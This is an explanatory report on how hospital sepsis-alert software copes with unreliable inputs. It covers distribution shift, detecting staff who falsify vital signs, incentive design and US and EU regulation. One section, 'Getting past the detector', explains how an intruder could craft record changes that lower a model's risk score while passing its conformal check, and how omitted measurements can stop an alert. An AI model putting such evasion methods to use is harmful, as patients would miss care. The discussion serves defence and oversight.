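The conformal guarantee holds only if new patients resemble the reference cases. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic cancer, the model's sets of answers were meant to include the right one 95 percent of the time, but did so about 85 percent of the time in a different group of patients.

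The guarantee is also an average, which can hide failures in particular groups. Suppose a hospital network aims for 90 percent. Among patients with no lactate result, the sets include the right answer for 96 percent at one hospital and 84 percent at another of the same size. The combined figure meets the 90 percent target, but the second hospital falls 6 percentage points short.

In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) found this kind of cancellation in models that predict death in intensive care. They chose a measurement that some hospitals record much more often than others, and set separate limits for patients with and without it. This typically cut the average error in the worse group by about 2 percentage points, from a starting level of 2.9 to 8.3 points depending on the model and dataset. But when they assessed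 each eICU hospital separately, the benefit shrank for all three models and became a slight harm for one. A hospital that buys a sepsis model with a conformal check therefore has to test it on its own patients, including those with missing measurements.

A conformal method can give a useful warning even when its guarantee fails. *The dashboard says "perfect"*, a study of computer network intrusions, tested one on data from a different year. Its prediction sets should have contained the right answer 90 percent of the time, but for the baseline model they did so only 15 to 38 percent of the time. In every trial, the share of cases where the method did not give exactly one answer rose sharply, and the researchers could see this without knowing any of the right answers. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues similarly suggest tracking COMPOSER's indeterminate rate weekly or monthly. A sudden rise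 on one ward could mean a faulty device, a new type of patient or a change in how staff record data.

### Patterns that no single reading reveals

Suppose that staff on a ward have recorded 2,000 heart rates and that, based on the bunching method's smooth curve, 4 percent of them, or 80, should equal 99. If the readings are independent, the standard deviation of that count is √(2,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 8.8. If 8 percent of the readings are 99, the count is 160, about nine standard deviations above the expected number and too many to plausibly attribute to chance.

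None of the 160 readings looks odd, because 99 is an ordinary heart rate. About half are honest entries that would have been there anyway, so the test can justify a closer look at the ward's recording habits, but not an accusation about a particular patient's chart.

The method needs plenty of data, because with only 50 readings, two 99s are expected and four would not be unusual. Readings from the same patient also tend to be similar, which makes chance clusters more likely than the formula assumes. If this doubled the standard deviation, the excess above would still be more than four and a half standard deviations, but a smaller one might no longer stand out from chance.

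An analyst who tests many values on many wards will also find patterns by chance. Testing 30 possible values on each of 40 wards means 1,200 tests, and about 27 would exceed two standard deviations even if everyone recorded honestly. A hospital should either use a much stricter cutoff or choose in advance which values to test, such as those next to its alert thresholds.

### Comparing the people who make the entries

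A pattern is more informative if it appears among some staff but not among others with similar patients. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to rank "agents", such as insurers, by how willing they seem to be to game a rule. Its main example is American health insurers that receive more public money when they report more diagnoses.

The method extends the theory of strategic classification. An agent whose patients truly have a diagnosis at rate d\* chooses to report the rate d that maximises

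R(d) − λ × c(d − d\*).

R is the payment and c is the cost of exaggerating. Chang and colleagues call λ, the weight on that cost, the gaming deterrence parameter. The lower λ is, the more the agent games. In their numerical example, R(d) = d and c is the square of the exaggeration, so each agent adds 1/(2λ) to the true rate.

| Insurer | True rate | λ | Reported rate | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
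| A | 5% | 10 | 10% | 5 points |
| B | 12% | 30 | About 13.7% | About 1.7 points |

An auditor who sees only the reported rates would investigate B, whose patients are sicker, and overlook A, which exaggerates three times as much. The auditor cannot calculate λ from the reported rate alone, because the true rate is unknown. Chang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, it is still possible to rank agents by λ. A statistical model estimates how often A and B would each have reported the diagnosis for the same patients. If A would have reported it more often, A has the lower λ. Repeating this comparison for every pair ranks all the agents.

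In a test on simulated data with 20 agents whose patients differed greatly, auditing the seven highest-ranked agents caught 86 percent of the five worst offenders on average, compared with 52 percent for a standard anomaly detector. Such detectors look for isolated points, but gamed entries may be neither rare nor extreme. The advantage disappeared when the agents had similar patients.

The evidence from real data is weak. Chang and colleagues ranked American states for gaming, using diabetes diagnoses in 37,893 Medicare patients, and compared the ranking with 104 facts about each state's health care. States that ranked higher tended to have more for-profit providers, which some researchers suspect of driving gaming. But only one of the five strongest positive correlations was statistically significant at the usual level, and about five of 104 comparisons would be significant by chance.

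On a ward, the agents could be nurses, and the reported rate could be the share of patients with a recorded breathing rate of 20 or below. The method's assumptions would then be hard to meet:

- Everyone gains from altering entries in the same direction. A worried nurse who records 20 as 22 violates this.
- Everyone faces the same reward and the same basic cost, apart from λ. A new nurse may dread calling a doctor far more than an experienced one does.
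- The data used to match patients are true. The same nurse may have typed the heart rate as well.
- No unrecorded difference between patients affects the result. Charge nurses often give the sickest patients to the most experienced staff, for reasons the record may not contain.
- Any agent could have treated any type of patient. A nurse on a maternity ward never sees the patients of a nurse in intensive care.

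The method also counts every remaining difference as gaming. A nurse who estimates breathing rates by eye and writes 18 for everyone would rank high for gaming, even if she had never thought about the alert. Chang and colleagues warn that people could use such rankings to make unfounded accusations, and recommend first running the method without acting on its results.

### Why most flags are wrong

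As with warnings about typing errors, most flags will be false if tampering is rare, even when the detector is accurate. Suppose that staff have altered 1 percent of inputs, and that a detector flags 90 percent of the altered inputs and 5 percent of the unaltered ones. Among 10,000 inputs, 100 are altered, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 unaltered inputs, so only 90 of its 585 flags, about 15 percent, are correct.

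If staff altered only one input in 1,000, fewer than 2 percent of flags would be correct. The 90 percent detection rate is also optimistic for small strategic changes.

Reducing false flags helps more than catching more altered inputs. If the detector passed 99 percent of honest inputs, nearly half of its flags would be correct, whereas catching all 100 altered inputs at the original false-flag rate would raise that share only from 15 to 17 percent. Checking the flagged inputs with a second, independent detector of equal accuracy would help even more. It would confirm 81 of the altered inputs and about 25 of the honest ones, so roughly three quarters of the confirmed flags would be correct. Running the same software again would not help, because it would repeat the same mistakes.

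Whether 15 percent is good enough depends on what a flag triggers. It may be acceptable if a nurse recounts a patient's breaths, which takes a minute. If a flag starts a disciplinary inquiry, about five of every six people under suspicion would be innocent.

### Training a model on altered records

Adversarial training is meant to make the model itself harder to mislead. At each training step, a program searches for the small change to a record that worsens the prediction most. The model then learns from the altered record, labelled with the correct diagnosis. The search resembles the attacks researchers use to test clinical models, but the developer runs it and limits how much it can change each value.

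The first drawback is that training takes longer, roughly ten times as long if each search takes ten steps. The second is lower accuracy on honest records. Suppose a model uses only breathing rate, and the search may move any rate by up to two breaths a minute. A patient with sepsis who breathes at 22 could then appear as 20, and a patient without it who breathes at 19 could appear as 21, so no threshold classifies both correctly. The model has to miss some real cases of sepsis or set off alerts for more patients without it.

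Other measurements can separate the two patients, so a developer could let the search alter only the values that staff type in. The model would then learn to rely more on laboratory results. This might protect against manipulation by a bedside nurse, but laboratory results arrive less often than vital signs, so the alert might come later. It would also not stop an intruder who can change laboratory data.

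Adversarial training protects only against the changes that the developer anticipated. A model that has learned to tolerate an error of two breaths per minute in the respiratory rate may still fail if someone enters 36.0 °C for a patient with a fever of 38.6 °C, or writes a persuasive note. No known study has measured how adversarial training affects a sepsis alert in use on a ward.

### Getting past the detector

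Someone who knows how a detector works can try to avoid triggering it. An intruder with copies of the model and its conformal check can search for changes that lower the risk score while keeping p above 0.05. The SurvAttack program applied a similar condition when it rejected altered records that did not resemble the original closely enough. Such a condition leaves fewer changes to choose from, which makes an attack harder but does not rule it out.

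A nurse doesn't need a program to make a false entry look normal, because 20 is already one of the most common breathing rates. If she learns that the hospital counts entries of 20, she can sometimes enter 18 or 19 instead. She could also evade a detector that updates itself by changing her habits gradually. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) describes Sepsyn-OLCP, a sepsis method whose reference set grows as new patients arrive. Such a set adapts to real changes in a hospital, but if staff repeatedly enter false values, those values gradually become part of what counts as normal.

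Random checks are harder to evade because they can catch a false count even when the number looks ordinary. A second nurse could recount the breaths of a few randomly chosen patients soon after the first count. Two honest counts would often differ, since breathing is irregular, but a nurse whose counts were consistently lower than her colleagues' recounts would stand out over time.

If a model declines to score unusual records, a person can prevent an alert by making the record look unusual, without making the patient look healthy. COMPOSER is more likely to decline a record with many missing measurements, so someone could try to prevent a score by leaving measurements out. The alert would then not fire, even though the detector was working as designed. COMPOSER's published evaluations used ordinary hospital records, so they do not show how easily a person could do this.

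### Unusual patients may be the sickest

Software that withholds the score when inputs are unusual can also harm a patient whose record is accurate. A person with a temperature of 41.9 °C, a heart rate of 190 and a lactate of 17 resembles few reference cases, because few patients are that ill. This patient may therefore get no alert, while someone with a milder infection does.

COMPOSER's overall figures are partly reassuring. It declined septic hours about half as often as non-septic ones, and across the test groups a median of 1.1 percent of septic patients had every septic hour declined. But in an intensive care unit where 4 percent of hours are septic, COMPOSER's approximate rates imply that it would decline about 50 of the 400 septic hours in every 10,000, along with 2,500 others. About one declined hour in 50 would therefore be septic. It is also unclear from these averages whether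 the declined patients were sicker than the rest.

Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how staff should treat an indeterminate result differently from a low score. They suggest grouping indeterminate cases by risk score and amount of missing data, so that the message for one group might recommend more laboratory tests. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, a 2026 review, proposes that an uncertain result should always lead to a set action, such as a confirmatory test or specialist referral, and that broad-spectrum treatment should continue where delay could kill.

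For a sepsis alert, the equivalent would be a visible message that the software could not score the patient, with a request to repeat the doubtful measurement. A simple rule such as SIRS or NEWS2 could keep running in the meantime. The patient with a heart rate of 190 would then still trigger an alert, because these rules count abnormal values regardless of how many earlier patients had similar ones.

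## Changing alerts, incentives and rules so that fewer inputs are altered

Checks and detectors look for false entries after staff have made them. A hospital can also change what staff gain by making them, although each such change gives staff something new to game. No known study has measured whether any of these changes reduces false entries behind sepsis alerts, so the case for each rests on theory and evidence about related problems.

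### A truthful way to decline an alert

In the earlier invented example, avoiding an alert saves a nurse 10 minutes, and each breath a minute she takes off the count is as bad for her as losing 4 minutes. She therefore records 21 and 22 as 20. If the hospital lets her record the true rate and decline the alert by logging a reason, which takes 3 minutes, a false count saves her only those 3 minutes. Changing the rate by even one breath is worse for her than losing 3 minutes, so she records what she counted.

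The true rate then stays in the record, and colleagues can read her reason and disagree with it. Hope and colleagues recommended a similar field for missed checks after staff described hiding them.

Staff may now choose "recent surgery" for every patient. If that answer silences the alert for 12 hours, it becomes the false entry that takes the least effort. The hospital can limit the damage by ending the exception if the next readings are worse, and by having a doctor review a random sample of declined alerts. Requiring a longer explanation could backfire, because if declining took 6 minutes instead of 3, the nurse would again gain by recording 21 as 20.

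### Thresholds for particular patients and wards

For patients with chronic lung disease who usually breathe fast, a higher alert limit for breathing rate removes the reason to falsify the count. NEWS2 already has a separate oxygen scale for some of these patients. But a doctor tired of calls could set the breathing-rate limit so high that the alert never fires. It would be safer to base the limit on readings from when the patient was well, require a second signature and set an expiry date.

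Thresholds can also differ between groups of patients. Rogers, Boussina and colleagues, in *Optimizing the Implementation of Clinical Predictive Models to Minimize National Costs*, proposed a framework for this in 2023. For each diagnostic category, which roughly matches a hospital department, a program chooses the threshold that minimises

(missed cases × cost of a missed case) + (false alarms × cost of a missed case / α).

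Here α is the number of false alarms that count as much as one missed case. The researchers tried values from 17 to 27. The table shows an invented example with α at 20, two possible thresholds and two wards of 1,000 patients. Losses are in units of one false alarm.

| Threshold | Ward with 100 septic patients | Ward with 10 septic patients |
|---|---|---|
| Low: catches 90% of cases, with false alarms for 20% of other patients | 10 missed, 180 false alarms, cost 380 | 1 missed, 198 false alarms, cost 218 |
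| High: catches 70% of cases, with false alarms for 5% of other patients | 30 missed, 45 false alarms, cost 645 | 3 missed, about 50 false alarms, cost 110 |

The first ward should use the low threshold and the second the high one.

Rogers and colleagues used Medicare claims from one San Diego health system, covering 670 patients with severe sepsis or septic shock and 19,565 others. From these, they estimated that sepsis in patients admitted for something else cost Medicare an extra $5.2 billion a year nationally. In a simulation with their most accurate model, an alert set to catch 80 percent of cases everywhere saved $3.9 billion of this. The best single threshold saved $4.3 billion, and separate thresholds saved $4.6 billion. The difference was larger with the least accurate model, where a single threshold saved $3 billion and separate thresholds saved up to $3.7 billion.

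These figures come from one health system's payments and from simulated alerts. Three of the researchers hold equity in a company that develops related products. A patient's diagnostic category is often unknown until discharge, so the researchers suggest using the method to set policy for whole departments.

The framework accounts for staff who ignore alerts but not for staff who alter inputs, and it creates a new way to game the threshold because the program uses each category's recorded number of septic patients. If doctors on the first ward recorded only 10 of their 100 cases, the program would select the high threshold, and the alert would miss 30 patients instead of 10. A hospital that sets thresholds this way should get its sepsis rates from independent chart reviews.

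### Smaller steps

A nurse has most to gain from a small change when one breath separates no work from 10 minutes of it. A hospital could divide the response into stages:

| Recorded breathing rate | Response | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or below | None | 0 minutes |
| 21–22 | Nurse recounts and checks the patient | 3 minutes |
| 23–24 | Senior nurse also sees the patient | 6 minutes |
| 25 or above | Nurse also calls a doctor | 9 minutes |

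Taking one breath off a rate of 21, 23 or 25 now saves 3 minutes but loses 4. Crossing two boundaries means taking off at least three breaths, which saves 6 minutes but loses at least 12. Crossing three means taking off at least five breaths, which saves 9 minutes but loses at least 20.

This works only if larger false entries lose the nurse more time. If a false entry loses the nurse 4 minutes whatever its size, a nurse whose patient breathes 25 times a minute still gains 5 minutes by recording 20. Stages can also spread false entries over several boundaries, which would make them harder for an analyst to find.

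The stages could also delay care. A patient with a respiratory rate of 22 breaths per minute and a raised lactate needs a doctor, so the system must be able to move a patient straight to the last stage when other results are abnormal.

### Fewer false alerts

An alert that is usually wrong gives even a conscientious nurse a reason to avoid it. Suppose that missing a true case of sepsis would weigh on her as heavily as 60 minutes of work. If 5 percent of alerts are correct, silencing one weighs on her, on average, as much as 3 minutes of work. If 10 percent are correct, the figure is 6 minutes, the level at which the nurse in the earlier example stopped altering counts.

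Rogers and colleagues measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which divides the odds of an alert in patients with sepsis by the odds in patients without it. Separate thresholds raised this ratio to as much as 116. When sepsis is rare, many alerts can be false even if the ratio is high. For example, an alert that catches 90 percent of cases and fires for 7 percent of other patients has a ratio of about 120. On a ward where 1 percent of patients have sepsis, nearly nine in ten of its alerts would be false.

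A hospital can always reduce false alerts by raising the threshold, but it then misses more cases, so it should publish both numbers together. A more trusted alert also gives staff more reason to overstate readings, because a nurse who cannot get a doctor to come gains more by recording a respiratory rate of 20 as 22.

### Inputs that cost nothing to change

An alert that counts orders is easy to influence, so the software could instead count a drug only once a nurse has given it and a blood culture only once the laboratory has received it. The same change would improve rules that suppress alerts, such as UCLA Health's.

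Developers can also leave orders out of a model altogether, and may lose little accuracy by doing so. Before patients met the sepsis criteria, Kamran and colleagues' simple model without orders did nearly as well as Epic's original model, though neither did well.

If an alert stops counting orders, staff can still influence it through the vital signs they enter. A typed breathing rate is almost as easy to change as an order, but dropping it from the alert would remove one of the few early signs of sepsis. Churpek and colleagues' proposal to record a nurse's concern separately is more promising. Staff could use a concern field strategically too, but its readers would know that it records an opinion, not a measurement.

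### Keeping alert data out of ward rankings

When managers rank wards on alert data, a nurse who alters an entry can protect the ward's figures as well as her own time. Staff in New Zealand's emergency departments falsified times under this kind of pressure. Managers still want to apply such pressure because acting on more alerts can save money. In Rogers and colleagues' simulation, with a moderately accurate model, savings rose from $3 billion to $4 billion when doctors acted on all alerts instead of half.

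The researchers suggest that Medicare's policymakers could use the framework to recommend minimum adherence rates. If payment or ranking depended on these rates, staff could raise them by preventing alerts they would have ignored. For example, a ward that acts on 70 of 100 alerts has an adherence rate of 70 percent. If staff prevent 20 of the other 30, the rate rises to 87.5 percent, though no patient gets better care.

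A hospital could instead use live data only for treating patients and judge wards on a random sample of charts, with independent recounts of some vital signs. This costs more and gives slower results. Staff may take more care on audit days, so the dates need to be unpredictable. Less pressure can also mean less improvement, as at the New Zealand hospital where some clinicians refused to falsify times and the hospital missed its target.

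### Whether to hide the threshold

The main argument for keeping an alert's limits secret is that a nurse who doesn't know the limit is 20 cannot aim for it. The case for secrecy is strongest for the weights of a learned model, because they would help an intruder and are of little use to a nurse.

Keeping a simple alert rule secret is a poor defence, because nurses can soon work it out. A nurse who is still unsure of the limit may record a respiratory rate of 16 rather than 20 to be safe. Her entry is then further from the true value, and the false entries no longer pile up at 20, where the bunching method could detect them.

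Keeping an alert's rules secret also makes honest mistakes more likely and harder to notice. If someone sets the respiratory rate limit to 30 by mistake, a nurse who doesn't know the rule may be reassured when a rate of 26 produces no alert, instead of noticing the error. A doctor who doesn't know that her own antibiotic order raised the score may treat the alert as a second opinion. Staff who don't know the suppression rules, like many of the Penn State trainees, can also silence an alert by accident.

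Staff should know an alert's inputs, thresholds and suppression rules. The hospital can share the full formula only with people who test the software, and keep secret which charts it will audit.

### American rules for sepsis software

The rules in force or due in late 2026 are mostly about faulty data and hostile attacks. None of the rules in the table deals directly with authorised staff who enter data strategically.

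| Rule | Hostile attack | Data quality | Strategic recording by staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA controls for sepsis software | No | Yes | Only through its effect on performance |
| FDA cybersecurity requirements and guidance | Yes | Partly | Only through logs |
| US certification of record software | Yes, through security criteria | Little after December 2026 | Only through logs |
| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Arguably, as a human error or inconsistency |

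FDA (2024) created a device type for sepsis prediction software on 2 April 2024, when it authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore. The product uses up to 22 inputs from the record and is for patients whose clinician already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. Its "special controls" also apply to later products of this type.

The manufacturer must test the software on data that match, in source and quality, the data it will receive in hospitals. It must also examine how precise the inputs need to be, whether results are reproducible after small changes to them, and what happens when inputs are missing. The order does not specify whether the small changes should be random or the most damaging ones a program can find. The choice could make a large difference, because changes found by a program did far more damage than random ones in the SurvAttack experiment.

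Labels must describe the inputs and outputs in detail and list situations in which the device may perform worse than expected. A manufacturer therefore cannot keep the inputs secret, though the order does not require it to publish the formula. Once the device is on sale, the manufacturer must monitor its performance and look for the causes of any change. If nurses began to record 22 as 20 and the software missed more cases, this monitoring could reveal the habit. FDA names poor input data as a risk to patients, but the order contains nothing about cybersecurity or deliberate alteration.

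Many hospitals were using alerts such as Epic's years before FDA set these requirements.

Separate provisions cover cybersecurity. Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to plan how they will find and fix vulnerabilities. FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices discusses threats specific to AI, including corrupted training data and inputs crafted to mislead a model, but such guidance does not bind manufacturers. Defences against intruders do not stop a nurse who types 20 instead of 22, because she is authorised to enter the data. A log of who entered each value could at least help an investigator.

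### The American rollback on transparency

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for record software. The programme is voluntary, but Medicare reduces payments to hospitals that do not use certified products. An earlier ONC rule required developers to supply "source attributes", also known as an AI model card, for predictive tools included in certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists source attributes such as intended uses, uses outside the tool's scope and descriptions of the training data. Developers also had to analyse and manage the tools' risks.

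ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule published on 28 October, ends these duties on 28 December 2026. When ONC proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. Developers had reported that most clinical users did not engage with the information. That is a fair criticism of model cards as a bedside tool, but a hospital committee choosing or testing an alert may still need the details. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

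Hospitals can still demand the same information when they buy software. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises them to review their contracts, because many of the removed functions will now depend on contracts and the market. A large hospital network can insist on this more easily than a small rural hospital.

ONC's final rule keeps two sets of requirements that are relevant to altered inputs. One is the privacy and security criteria, which ONC had proposed to drop and which include those for access controls and audit logs. The other is the requirement that users can give feedback on rule-based decision support, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. A hospital could use this feedback to collect reasons for declining an alert, although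 the rule does not require anyone to act on them.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those from their interaction with people. They must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how they work, for example with poisoned training data or inputs designed to cause a mistake. Developers of systems that keep learning in use must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

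The security duty does not cover a nurse charting her own patient, because she is neither unauthorised nor a third party. A false count might qualify as an inconsistency caused by interaction with people. If so, a developer would have to make the system tolerate such entries, but would not have to find out why staff make them. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. This applies more directly to how a hospital records data, though it does not specifically require the data to be true.

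These duties do not yet apply because an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, postponed them. They will apply to AI medical devices that need assessment by an outside body from 2 August 2028, a year later than before (Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*). For the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency triage, they will apply from 2 December 2027. The amendment also limits some of the Act's requirements where medical device law already gives equal or better protection, and the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to set out the details.

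Some sepsis alerts may never have to meet Article 15 of the EU AI Act. The Act is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, so a plain SIRS alert, the easiest kind to game at the bedside, probably falls outside it. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a learned alert already on the market before the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly, but this exemption does not last for systems intended for public authorities.
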